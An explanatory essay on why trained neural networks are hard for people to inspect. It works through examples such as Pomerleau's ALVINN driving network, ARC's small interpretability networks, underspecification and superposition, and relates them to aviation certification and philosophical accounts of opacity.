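# Why neural networks are hard for people to inspect, and what this means for certifying and repairing them

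## How a network learned from examples differs from a program someone wrote

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs by doing arithmetic with a set of stored numbers. Programmers decide how many numbers there are and how the arithmetic runs, but an automatic procedure sets the numbers' values, adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs match a collection of examples. Neural networks recognise images, steer vehicles and share out work among computers, and very large ones write chatbots' replies. On many such tasks they outperform software written by hand.

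Engineers usually check or change software by reading it, but the numbers in a neural network are hard to read this way. This matters most where a failure could kill people. A new airliner component, for instance, must be certified before it flies, which means an authority must find, on stated evidence, that it meets the requirements for its use. A common argument in software engineering is that networks are opaque, meaning people can access every part and still not see why the whole behaves as it does, and that this makes certification, repair and much else harder. The argument starts from how networks are made.

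### Neurons, weights and training

The basic unit, the neuron, takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The weights are the stored numbers mentioned above, and they determine what the network computes. A common nonlinear function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the outputs of the one before. Hidden layers are those between the input and the output.

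Here is a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1, and one output, y:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

The first of the two hidden neurons has weights 1 and −1, and the second has −1 and 1. The output y adds their results with weights of 1 and 1, for six weights in all. If x1 is 0.9 and x2 is 0.4, the first neuron computes ReLU(0.5) = 0.5, the second computes ReLU(−0.5) = 0, and y is 0.5. If x1 is 0.2 and x2 is 0.8, the first computes ReLU(−0.6) = 0, the second computes ReLU(0.6) = 0.6, and y is 0.6. The output is the distance between the inputs for every pair, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 differ only in sign, and ReLU changes the negative one to 0 and leaves the other unchanged.

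A person chose those six weights for illustration. Training would have to find them from examples, such as the pair (0.9, 0.4) with the right answer 0.5. It starts with random weights, runs an example through the network and measures the error, often as the square of the difference between the output and the right answer. For each weight, it then works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

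To illustrate one such step, suppose five of the weights are already right and the sixth, which leads from the first hidden neuron to the output, is 0.5 when it should be 1. (Training adjusts all the weights at once, but the other five stay fixed here to keep the arithmetic short.) On the example above, the output is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 instead of 0.5, so the squared error is 0.0625. The slope of the error with respect to the sixth weight is 2 × (0.25 − 0.5) × 0.5 = −0.25, so raising the weight lowers the error. If the procedure raises the weight by a tenth of the slope's size, the weight becomes 0.525, the output 0.2625 and the squared error about 0.056. The procedure then moves on to the next example. People chose the layout of the network, the examples, the measure of error and the size of the steps, but nobody considered what the sixth weight was for.

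A network that controls something usually has one output per available action, and the action with the highest score is chosen. Guy Katz (2020) gives a small example in *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling*, with two inputs, three hidden neurons and two actions. For the inputs 1 and 0, the actions score 1 and 0, so the first is selected. For the inputs 0 and 1, they score 0 and 3, so the second is selected.

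### The same calculation as a program

A programmer who needed the distance between two numbers would write something like this:

```
def sensor_disagreement(altitude_a, altitude_b):
    # Both readings are scaled to run from 0 to 1.
    # The cockpit warning uses the result.
    if altitude_a > altitude_b:
        return altitude_a - altitude_b
    else:
        return altitude_b - altitude_a
```

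This function and the six-weight network return the same number for every pair of inputs, but the function also contains information that doesn't affect the calculation. Its names identify the inputs as altitudes from two sensors, its comments record the scale and purpose, and its two branches correspond to two cases the programmer had in mind. A colleague who has never met the programmer can therefore tell what the function should do and notice if it does something else. Nothing in the network's formula indicates that it has to do with altitudes or cockpits.

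Aviation engineers also keep a documented link between each requirement and the part of the design that meets it, a practice they call traceability. According to *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, the current software standard requires such links in both directions, so that a developer can justify every line of code by some requirement. In the program above, each branch can be traced to the requirement "report how far apart the two readings are". In the network, the six weights meet that requirement jointly, and no sensible requirement calls for a weight of −1 between the second input and the first neuron.

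With six weights this hardly matters, since a person can work out by hand what they do together. Networks in practical use have from thousands to many billions of weights.

### Pomerleau's grassy roadsides

An early case from the small end shows how a network can come to depend on something that nobody meant it to use. Around 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was building a self-driving system called ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network). Its input was a camera image, shrunk to a grid of 30 by 32 points. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network* describes a version with five hidden neurons and 30 outputs, which stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The network in the highway tests had four hidden neurons, and for that size the speech researcher Alex Waibel, in *ALVINN*, a set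 of lecture slides, counts 3,994 weights. (The neurons used an S-shaped function in place of ReLU, but the principle is the same.)

A person supplied the examples by driving. *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) explains that the system paired each camera image with the driver's steering at that moment. It added 14 shifted and rotated copies of each image, with the steering corrected to match, so that the examples would include a vehicle that had strayed from its lane. It then adjusted the network's weights using these examples. Training took about a hundred cycles of two and a half seconds each, or roughly four minutes of driving.

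After training on two miles of a divided four-lane highway, one network drove by itself for about four miles. Pomerleau thought it was somewhat lucky to get that far, since the stretch had no guardrails and little traffic, and the vehicle often swerved slightly when other cars appeared. At a bridge with concrete barriers along the edge, it veered so sharply that the safety driver had to take over.

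To find out why, Pomerleau drew the weights as pictures. Each input corresponded to a spot in the camera image, so the weights leading into a hidden neuron could be drawn as a grid of the same shape, with white squares for positive weights, black for negative and grey for those near zero. In all four grids the large weights lay in the upper corners, and the centre and bottom of the image had little influence. Throughout the two miles of training, the upper left corner had shown only the grass of the central strip. The farther left the vehicle drifted, the bigger the patch of grass became and the more the driver steered right, so the size of the patch was a good guide to steering as long as there was grass. Pomerleau also ran the network on 180 test images, and its average steering error more than doubled on the 32 that had a guardrail on the left side of the road.

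Davide Castelvecchi, who later interviewed Pomerleau for Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* in 2016, reports that the cause emerged only after extensive tests of how the software responded to different images. Castelvecchi attributes the difficulty to the way networks store what they have learned, which is spread over the strengths of many connections, with no fixed place for any one item. Pomerleau was more confident in his thesis. By 1992 people already often complained that nobody understood how networks worked, and he answered that they were "not just black boxes" and that people could analyse them. But he could not explain a column of large weights at the far right of the grid for one hidden neuron in a different driving network, and he called it puzzling.

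More driving might not have fixed the fault, because training lowers the total error over all the examples, and bridges are rare. A network that steers by the grass can do a little better on thousands of ordinary images, much worse on a handful, and still have a lower total error. Pomerleau first tried adding random speckle to the training images, but this made matters worse because it hid the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass visible. He fixed the fault by altering whole patches of the image, mostly near the upper corners, in three out of every four presentations. Sometimes the system recoloured an existing patch, and sometimes it added one the size of a passing car or a guardrail. The corners then stopped being a reliable guide, and the large weights there shrank. The retrained network crossed the same bridge and on its best run covered 21.2 miles, a record at the time,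 before failing when the width of the road changed.

If a programmer had written the first version, the rule "steer by the grass" would have been a line of code, and a reviewer could have objected to it. In the network, the rule existed only as a pattern across several thousand numbers, and Pomerleau looked for it because the vehicle had swerved.

### The argument and where it comes from

In a 2020 paper, Katz writes that neural networks are opaque "because they are generated by computers and not by humans". Engineers can see that a network performs well without fully understanding how it reaches its decisions, which makes it nearly impossible for people to reason about whether it is correct. Katz points to image-recognition networks that performed very well until researchers made tiny changes to the pictures. When he wrote, automatic tools could prove facts about networks, but only about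 networks of limited size. Finding a fault also does not show how to correct it.

His main example is DeepRM, which uses a network to assign waiting jobs to computers. It matched or beat the best hand-written schedulers, but occasionally tried to give resources to a job that did not exist. Its developers added an override rule, which is hand-written code that replaces the network's output under stated conditions. Katz proposes a better way of writing such rules. In *Scenario-assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yerushalmi, Amir, Katz and colleagues later made the same complaint about networks that learn by trial and error, whose opacity makes it difficult to ensure that they meet engineers' requirements.

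In 2019 SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, set up a joint committee concerned entirely with certification, which Katz's version does not mention. In April 2021 the committee issued a 61-page document, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (2021), which SAE International describes as a gap analysis of how and why the existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. A later slide presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), named after the standard the committee has been drafting to fill the gap, summarizes the concerns by contrasting conventional design with learned models. Conventional design is "done by humans for humans", with source code that traces to functional requirements. A learned model has a complex design that people cannot directly understand, and its machine-generated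 details do not directly trace to the function's purpose.

Put together, the two versions give an argument with three premises:

(P1) An optimiser, meaning the automatic procedure that adjusts the weights, chose them to fit examples, and no person intended them one by one.

(P2) Weights that come about in this way do not come in units people can read.

(P3) Certifying, modifying, extending and reasoning about systems, as engineers practise these tasks, depend on people reading the parts.

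(C) So these four tasks become harder for networks, or need other methods.

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the aerospace engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer nearly state the whole chain as it applies to certification. They observe that the intended behaviour of a learned system emerges from its training and not from written "shall" statements, which is close to P1. They add that people cannot interpret the weights (P2), which limits the links engineers can draw between requirements and implementation (P3 in the case of traceability). They also report that the concerns in the committee's document led to the conclusion that the traditional methods do not give enough confidence on their own.

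The altitude program illustrates P3's point. An authority certifying the program can ask which requirement each line serves. An engineer modifying it to count disagreements below 0.05 as zero can see where the new condition belongs. A programmer extending it to a third sensor would add an input and compare the readings in pairs. Anyone can reason about the program and see that its result is never negative, because each branch subtracts a reading from one at least as large. All these tasks begin with reading the parts and knowing what they are for.

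P1 and P2 are both factual claims, but they need different kinds of evidence. P1 is about a network's history, so we can settle it by looking at how the developers made the network. P2 is about the finished network. It may be more true of some networks than others, and better tools for reading networks could make it less true, so the evidence has to come from mathematics and experiment. Katz's "because" adds another factual claim, that the weights are unreadable because of their origin. The 2021 survey orders the ideas differently. It starts from the weights tracing to no requirement and treats the loss of transparency as a result of that.

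P3 describes the current practice of engineers and authorities, who could in principle work differently. A regulator could make it false by accepting a different kind of evidence, even if no network changed. The conclusion is therefore that the four tasks get harder if practice stays as it is, and that if it changes, they need methods that do not begin with someone reading the parts.

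## What it means to call a network opaque

P2, the second premise, is that trained weights do not come in units people can read. To test it, we need to know what would count as reading them, and the usual term, "black box", is too vague to help. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) notes that scholars have identified several distinct problems under that label, including opacity, unpredictability, a lack of technical literacy and the size of the calculations.

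The argument about engineering depends on the narrower sense of "opaque" introduced earlier. A system is opaque to a person who can inspect every part of it and still not work out from the parts why it behaves as it does. A system can be secret, unpredictable, random or large without being opaque in this sense.

Opacity is different from secrecy and unpredictability. A lender may score applicants with a one-page formula that it keeps secret but that anyone who saw it would understand. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give the example of a ball placed on the peak of a roof. Nobody can predict which side it will roll down, because the slightest push decides that, but everybody understands why it rolls. Conversely, people who use a network to read handwritten digits may be able to predict its answer to almost any clear 7 and have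 no idea how it gets there.

Randomness and opacity are separate properties of a chatbot, though they are easy to confuse. A chatbot's network computes a score for every possible next word, and the same text produces the same scores, apart from tiny rounding differences. A few lines of ordinary code then pick a word at random, favouring high scores, which is why chatbots often give different replies to the same question. If engineers change that code to always pick the top-scoring word, the replies stop varying, but the network is as hard to understand as before.

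Size is harder to separate from opacity, because large systems usually are opaque. Still, a telephone directory with a million entries is easy to inspect, while some tiny networks are opaque. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, trains very small networks on simple puzzles and tries to explain them completely. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) describes three that look for the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest has 10 weights and handles lists of two. It errs about once in 13,000 tries, and the researchers could derive that rate from the weights. They more or less understood the second, which has 32 weights and handles lists of three. The third has 432 weights and 16 hidden neurons, handles lists of ten, and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out roughly what five of its neurons compute (one keeps track of the largest number before the latest),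 but most of the others have denser connections. ARC's strict standard requires an explanation to yield the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, at least as efficiently as testing the network on random lists would. By that standard the 432-weight network remained unexplained, though its weights would fit on a single page. Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, an August talk on these networks, still described them as potentially "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

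### Knowing every step and knowing why

Philosophers of science began discussing opacity in connection with computer simulations, such as climate models. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque relative to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. Which elements are relevant depends on the process and on the person, since one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to write down. The process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. Humphreys argues that simulations are essentially opaque to people because "no human can examine and justify every element" of the computation.

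*On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, applies the idea to large language models, the networks behind chatbots, on the ground that neither users nor engineers can follow the steps behind an output in real time. But speed is a poor test of opacity because, as Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, and a programmer can still understand it afterwards from the code and logs. The calculation's length is a better candidate, because checking a printout of every step could take longer than a lifetime.

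Even unlimited time to check calculations might not be enough to understand a result. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every calculation in a simulation. Susan knows that some variable rose above 1 at a certain step, but she may not see which earlier values caused the rise or know what would have followed if one calculation had gone wrong. She would then have the knowledge that Humphreys asks for without understanding the result.

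Beisbart therefore calls a method opaque to the extent that average scientists find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise, even though they know its rules and how they implemented it. Following the philosopher Alison Hills, Beisbart treats understanding as partly the ability to say how an outcome would change if the set-up were slightly different, and what change to the set-up would have led to a different outcome, so P2 can be tested by checking whether people can do this.

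One objection is that scientists can answer such questions by running the program again with a change. Beisbart replies that climate simulations take too much computing time for this to be easy. Beisbart also considers the reply that it would be odd to count the machine's work as the person's understanding, but leaves open whether it succeeds. The point about computing time does not apply to most networks, which answer quickly; Pomerleau ran his on 180 test images. People can easily collect a network's answers to "what if" questions one at a time, but it is hard to get from many such answers to a reason that covers the next case.

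Climate scientists also have an advantage over network engineers, because they work with a model that somebody wrote down before the program ran. When the British Met Office's HadCM3 model gave a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres from 1990 to 2100, scientists could explain the figure, at least in outline, by the model's starting state, its equations for air and ocean, and the evidence that the program solved them properly. According to P1, nobody wrote down such a model for a trained network, so anyone who wants a description at that level has to discover it.

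### Where the obstacle lies

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning. A company may keep its system secret, the person inspecting it may lack the technical skill to read it, or an expert who can see everything may still struggle because the machine optimises over very many numbers at once, which is not how people reason. Disclosure removes the first source and education the second, but neither removes the third. Pomerleau, for example, had built ALVINN himself and still could not explain one column of its weights. Creel therefore sets aside secrecy and lack of skill, and studies only the opacity that remains for skilled people who built or use a system.

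These people may also want to know different things, and Creel distinguishes three levels of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing the algorithm, the general rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the data and the hardware. In the previous section's altitude program, the algorithm is "report the distance between the readings", and the code does this with two branches. Someone who knew both still couldn't tell from them that a sensor had jammed on last Tuesday's flight. Creel's own example is a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data even when the algorithm and the code are correct.

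Having one kind of transparency does not guarantee the others. Creel observes that a person with the input and the weights could trace the response of every neuron in a modest image-recognition network and predict its answer. The person would still lack functional transparency, because they would not know what rule the network had learned or how much each neuron contributed to the result.

### Lipton's three tests

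In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton asked what people mean when they say that some models are easy to interpret and neural networks are not. He found no agreed meaning and separated three ways a model can be transparent.

Simulatability means that a person could take the input and the weights and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton thinks human minds are so limited that people could disagree about it by only several orders of magnitude. Decomposability means that every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Deep networks often lack this property, and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reports that Humphreys later named this failure "representational opacity", meaning that internal features match no familiar concept in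 language. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution. Lipton notes that nobody could give such a guarantee for modern deep networks.

Stein and Raidl distinguish "learning opacity", a lack of understanding of training, from "prediction opacity", which concerns the finished network. Access to the training process may do little to reduce learning opacity. A network's designers can record every weight at every moment of training and still be surprised by it, as when a network that memorised its examples long ago suddenly begins to do well on new ones.

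Stepping through a calculation is the weakest of Lipton's tests. Creel objects that tracing one path reveals little about the whole program, since a program that stops at once with an error message is easy to follow on that input. ARC's 432-weight network gives a second reason to doubt the test. It needs 2,880 multiplications to process a list of ten numbers, so a person taking ten seconds per multiplication could work through one list in eight hours, and would then be in Susan's position.

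### Five hard cases

The six-weight network from the previous section is not opaque on any definition that concerns the finished network. A person can work through it in a minute, and each hidden neuron has a meaning: how far one input exceeds the other. But training can fail to find the weights. If one hidden neuron starts with two negative weights, its weighted sum is never above zero for inputs between 0 and 1, so ReLU returns 0 for every example. The slope of the error with respect to that neuron's weights is then also 0, so training never changes them, and the other neuron cannot compute the distance alone. If each starting weight is as likely to be negative as positive, 7 starts in 16 leave at least one neuron stuck. So even this small network lacks the training guarantee that a linear model has, though a person can see why training fails.

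A linear model with 10,000 inputs has the guarantee, given enough suitable data, but it is less simulatable than ARC's opaque network because it takes longer to step through, about 28 hours at ten seconds a multiplication. Lipton adds that its weights may be less informative than they seem. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also record old age, infancy or weak immunity. By Beisbart's standard, though, the 10,000-input model is only slightly opaque, because raising one input by 1 changes the output by that input's weight, whatever the other 9,999 inputs are. Even the six-weight network is less simple in this respect, since raising x1 increases its output when x1 is the larger input and decreases it when x1 is the smaller.

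A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is over 150. In an evenly balanced tree with a million end branches, reaching any answer takes 20 questions. A doctor can follow one decision in a minute, but nobody can hold the whole tree in mind. For this reason, Lipton suggests splitting simulatability into two kinds, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed to reach one answer. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) warns that simple rules stop being transparent when there are too many of them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limited the depth of its standard trees to keep them simulatable. A tree does well on decomposability, provided its questions are about things people recognise.

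Ten million lines of old hand-written code are opaque in Humphreys's sense to any one person, because reading them at a thousand lines a day, 250 days a year, would take 40 years. They may also lack functional transparency, because programmers patch such code for decades with kludges, local fixes that make something work for no principled reason. Creel describes climate models with this problem, and also cosmologists who ran the same calculation through two standard software packages and discovered coding errors previously unknown in their field. Lipton's question about training has no direct counterpart here, though old design notes and the memories of retired programmers may serve some of the same purpose.

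Old code and neural networks are opaque for different reasons, and the remedies differ too. Julian Newman argues in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* that the opacity of simulations comes from poor software engineering rather than the limits of the human mind. If so, better practice could prevent it. A maintainer can also read one function out of the ten million lines and often work out what its author intended. A network's weights offer no such starting point because nobody wrote them with an intention in mind.

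Still, the comparison weakens Katz's claim that networks are opaque because computers generate them. People wrote the old code, yet it is opaque, and people understand ARC's 10-weight network, which a computer trained. Katz could still be right that training tends to produce opaque networks at useful sizes, but that claim needs its own evidence.

A language model whose weights are public fails more of these tests than any of the other four systems. A fairly small one has 7 billion weights and does roughly one multiplication per weight for each word or piece of a word it produces. A person doing one multiplication a second, nonstop, would need more than 200 years to produce a single word. Single neurons seldom have one clear meaning (one hypothesis, superposition, is that the network stores more features than it has neurons), and nobody can derive the outcome of training in advance. Of Burrell's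 three sources of opacity, only the mismatch remains for an expert studying such a model, because the weights are not secret and the expert does not lack skill. The model does pass the test of run transparency, because anyone with the weights, the text and a record of the random draws can replay a reply and save every intermediate number.

### Opaque to whom, about what, and in how much time

Whether a system is opaque depends on the person, the question and the time allowed. A doctor can find out why the million-branch tree flagged one patient, but not what the tree does in general. The old code is opaque to a new employee this week, but may not be to a team with five years to study it. Beisbart and San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, both treat opacity as a matter of degree, which fits these cases better than a yes or no.

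Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some cases of opacity in simulation and machine learning are not caused by the limitations of the person looking and do not vary with them, although most accounts trace opacity to such limitations. If that is right, hiring better engineers would not help with those cases. Opacity would still depend on what is being asked about the network. Engineers who cannot say how a steering network recognises a road may be able to show that it never uses the top corner of the image, if all the weights leading from there are zero.

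So "networks are opaque" is an incomplete claim, and Lipton asks anyone making a claim about interpretability to define the term first. In a certification dispute, someone who calls a network opaque would have to specify to which engineers, with respect to which requirement, and given how many months of work.

### Looking inside and making sense of it

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes a black box as a model whose inputs and outputs we can see, without seeing why it produces those outputs. This can happen because we have no access to the model's internals, as when someone uses a chatbot through a website. It can also happen with full access, since someone who has downloaded the weights can look at every number and may still not know what the numbers mean.

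In November 2026 the physicist Barak Shoshany asked a university audience which groups of experts fully understand how modern AI works. The answer on the slide was that AIs are black boxes and nobody fully understands them. Henry (2026), a self-described armchair researcher who was in the audience, agrees in the blog post *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* that nobody fully understands them, but objects to calling them black boxes. Anyone who holds the weights can look inside a network, even though users without that access cannot. Researchers have not finished understanding what they see there, which Henry considers ordinary for a young science. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does.

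Henry is right about the distinction, though calling the condition ordinary does little to help an engineer who needs an answer before an aircraft flies. The opposite mistake is to think that access to a network is enough to understand it. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise this mistake in *Seeing without knowing*, observing that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. An aviation authority can require a manufacturer to hand over the weights, the training data and a log of every training step. P2 is a claim about what the authority's engineers could do with that complete access.

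## Why training leaves a network hard to read

The authority's engineers could use a log of every training step to trace how each weight got its value, but not to learn what the weight is for. Every change in the log was made for the same reason, to lower the error on the examples just processed. A history of edits to ordinary code helps a reader more, because programmers make changes for different reasons and often write the reasons down.

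The log supports P1, but P2 does not follow yet, because weights that nobody intended could still be readable, as they were in ARC's 10-weight network. Researchers have offered several explanations of why larger networks are usually hard to read, some of which explain more than others.

### Training counts only the error

Training compares sets of weights only by their error, so it treats two sets with the same error as equally good, even if a person could understand one easily and the other not at all. Engineers often add a second term to the error, for example to discourage very large weights, but the usual terms do not measure whether anyone could understand the result.

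A company like that might still end up with some readable programs, and networks can also become legible as a by-product. Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that changing the layout of an image-recognition network to help its later layers learn also made the neurons in its last layer far easier to interpret. The missing term therefore explains why nothing in training pushes towards legible weights, but it doesn't explain why the weights so often end up illegible.

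### Different weights, same function

The examples do not determine the weights either. In the six-weight network, y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), doubling the weights into the first hidden neuron, from 1 and −1 to 2 and −2, doubles the neuron's result, because ReLU(2z) = 2 × ReLU(z). Halving the neuron's outgoing weight, from 1 to 0.5, then restores the network's original output. For inputs of 0.9 and 0.4, the neuron gives 1 instead of 0.5, and multiplying that by the new outgoing weight gives 0.5, as before. The same works for any positive factor if the outgoing weight is divided by it, so infinitely many sets of weights compute this function, and they all fit any example equally well.

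Swapping the two hidden neurons, along with their weights, doesn't change the network's output either. ARC's unexplained 432-weight network has 16 hidden neurons, which can be arranged in about 21 trillion orders.

Neither change makes a network much harder to read, just as renaming variables or reordering independent lines in a program does little to confuse other programmers. The main consequence is that the size of a single weight means little by itself, since a 2 in one network may do the same job as a 1 in another.

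Mixing several properties into each number makes a network even harder to read. This can happen where a layer passes on its sums without applying ReLU, as in a word embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a word. Suppose the first number measured how royal a word is and the second how female. The network could instead store their sum and their difference, and the next layer could recover royalty by adding the two stored numbers and halving the result, and femaleness by subtracting and halving. The outputs would be identical for every word, but neither stored number would stand for anything a reader would recognise.

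*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about any mixture that a later layer can undo. It adds that a function such as ReLU gives individual neurons a special status because it acts on each one separately. This may make neurons more likely to correspond to recognisable properties, but does not guarantee it.

### Different functions, same test score

Networks with these weight settings all behave identically, but training can also produce networks that behave differently and fit the examples equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many networks that score about the same on test examples kept out of training (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020).

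Data may not determine a model's parameters, even when the model has no neurons. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which infected people pass on a disease, and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 and D is 10 days, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2 days. Both versions fit the early data, but in a population without immunity, the share of people infected at once peaks at about 30% in the first and under 5% in the second.

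D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in large networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On ordinary test photographs, they were right 75.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as much. The spread was much smaller for some other alterations, such as 0.3 points for changes in brightness. A network's score on the ordinary photographs gave little indication of how it would do on the altered ones.

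Two of these networks typically gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings.

The researchers found similar differences in networks meant for practical use. Ten networks for diagnosing eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera not used in their training than on the standard test. The researchers also produced 100 networks from the language model BERT, each trained to judge how similar two sentences are. The networks' judgements matched people's about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured how strongly each network associated various jobs with women. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the random seeds.

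A model can be underspecified without being opaque. β and D both have plain meanings, but the early data still leave the forecast open. In a neural network, underspecification means that the training data and test score don't determine what the network does inside, so engineers can't study those instead of the weights. They have to examine the particular network they intend to use, and their explanation of it may not hold for the next one trained in the same way.

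### One concept in many neurons

People who examine a network would like each neuron to stand for one thing, but concepts need not line up with single neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, credits Smolensky with making this observation in 1986.

The six-weight network shows why training permits this. If we replace its first hidden neuron with two copies whose outgoing weights are 0.3 and 0.7, then for inputs of 0.9 and 0.4 the copies contribute 0.15 and 0.35, which add up to the same 0.5 as before. The error is unchanged, so it gives no reason to prefer one neuron to two. In a large network, the neurons that share a calculation are rarely exact copies, and each may also contribute to other calculations.

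The number of neurons used to represent a feature varies within a single network. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curved edge or the topic of a sentence. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports a search for more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The early layers represented many features with combinations of neurons, while some neurons in the middle layers seemed dedicated to a single higher-level feature.

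Spreading information across many neurons makes a network slower to read, but not necessarily unreadable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) usually had to change many neurons to make a language model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Similarly, when old code scatters one tax rule over ten files, a maintainer needs time to find all the pieces but can make some sense of each one.

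### More features than neurons

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, are harder to understand. Cammarata recalls a famous one in an image-recognition network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions, so that they share neurons. Researchers had already suggested this when Elhage and colleagues set out to demonstrate it in 2022.

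A small case shows what "directions" means here. Suppose a network must store three features, the colours red, green and blue, in only two numbers. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives this arrangement:

- red is (1, 0)
- green is (−0.5, 0.87)
- blue is (−0.5, −0.87)

Drawn on paper, the three pairs are arrows of length 1, each at 120 degrees to the others. (The 0.87 is half the square root of 3, rounded.) To store several colours at once, the network adds their pairs. To read a colour back, it multiplies the stored pair by that colour's pair, position by position, and adds the two products.

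If only red is present, the network stores (1, 0). The readings for red, green and blue are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference, caused by the overlap between the arrows, and ReLU changes them to 0. The result, (1, 0, 0), is exactly right, and the network also recovers green or blue exactly when either is present alone.

If red and green are both present, the network stores (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. ReLU removes the −1, so the network identifies the right colours but at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel out to (0, 0), which is also what the network stores when no colours are present.

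Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often the colours occur together. Say each is present with probability p, independently of the others. A network without superposition could give red and green a number each and always answer p for blue, the best fixed guess. Its average squared error would be p(1 − p). The network with three arrows errs only when two colours are present, with a squared error of 0.5, or when all three are, with a squared error of 3. Its average is

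0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

When p is 1/2, the overlapping arrows have an error of 0.56, compared with 0.25 for the other design. The two designs tie at p = 1/3. When p is 1/10, the overlapping arrows have the lower error, 0.0165 compared with 0.09. So if features are rare, a procedure that lowers only the error should tend to pack them together. The explanations above showed only that training does not penalize an illegible arrangement, but in this case it should favor one, because the illegible arrangement has the lower error.

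Elhage and colleagues tested the idea by training small networks to store five features, some more important than others, in two numbers. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Networks without ReLU never stored more features than they had numbers. The researchers also showed that small networks can calculate with features packed this way. Their test case was the absolute value, ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), which the six-weight network computes for z = x1 − x2.

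The first stored number in the colour network rises with red and falls with both green and blue, so it would look polysemantic to someone who inspected only that number. The network represents each colour by the direction of one of the three arrows. Someone who had only the weights of a large network would have to discover thousands of such directions without knowing how many there were.

A polysemantic neuron does not prove that a network uses superposition, and *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. In the word embedding that stored a sum and a difference, each number responded to two properties, but the embedding held no more properties than numbers, and a later layer could recover both properties exactly.

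Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results applied to real networks. They also found it hard to define a feature, which matters because the claim that features outnumber neurons depends on how one counts features. Superposition nevertheless became the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Cammarata, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) challenged that explanation with evidence from much larger networks.

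### What people do choose

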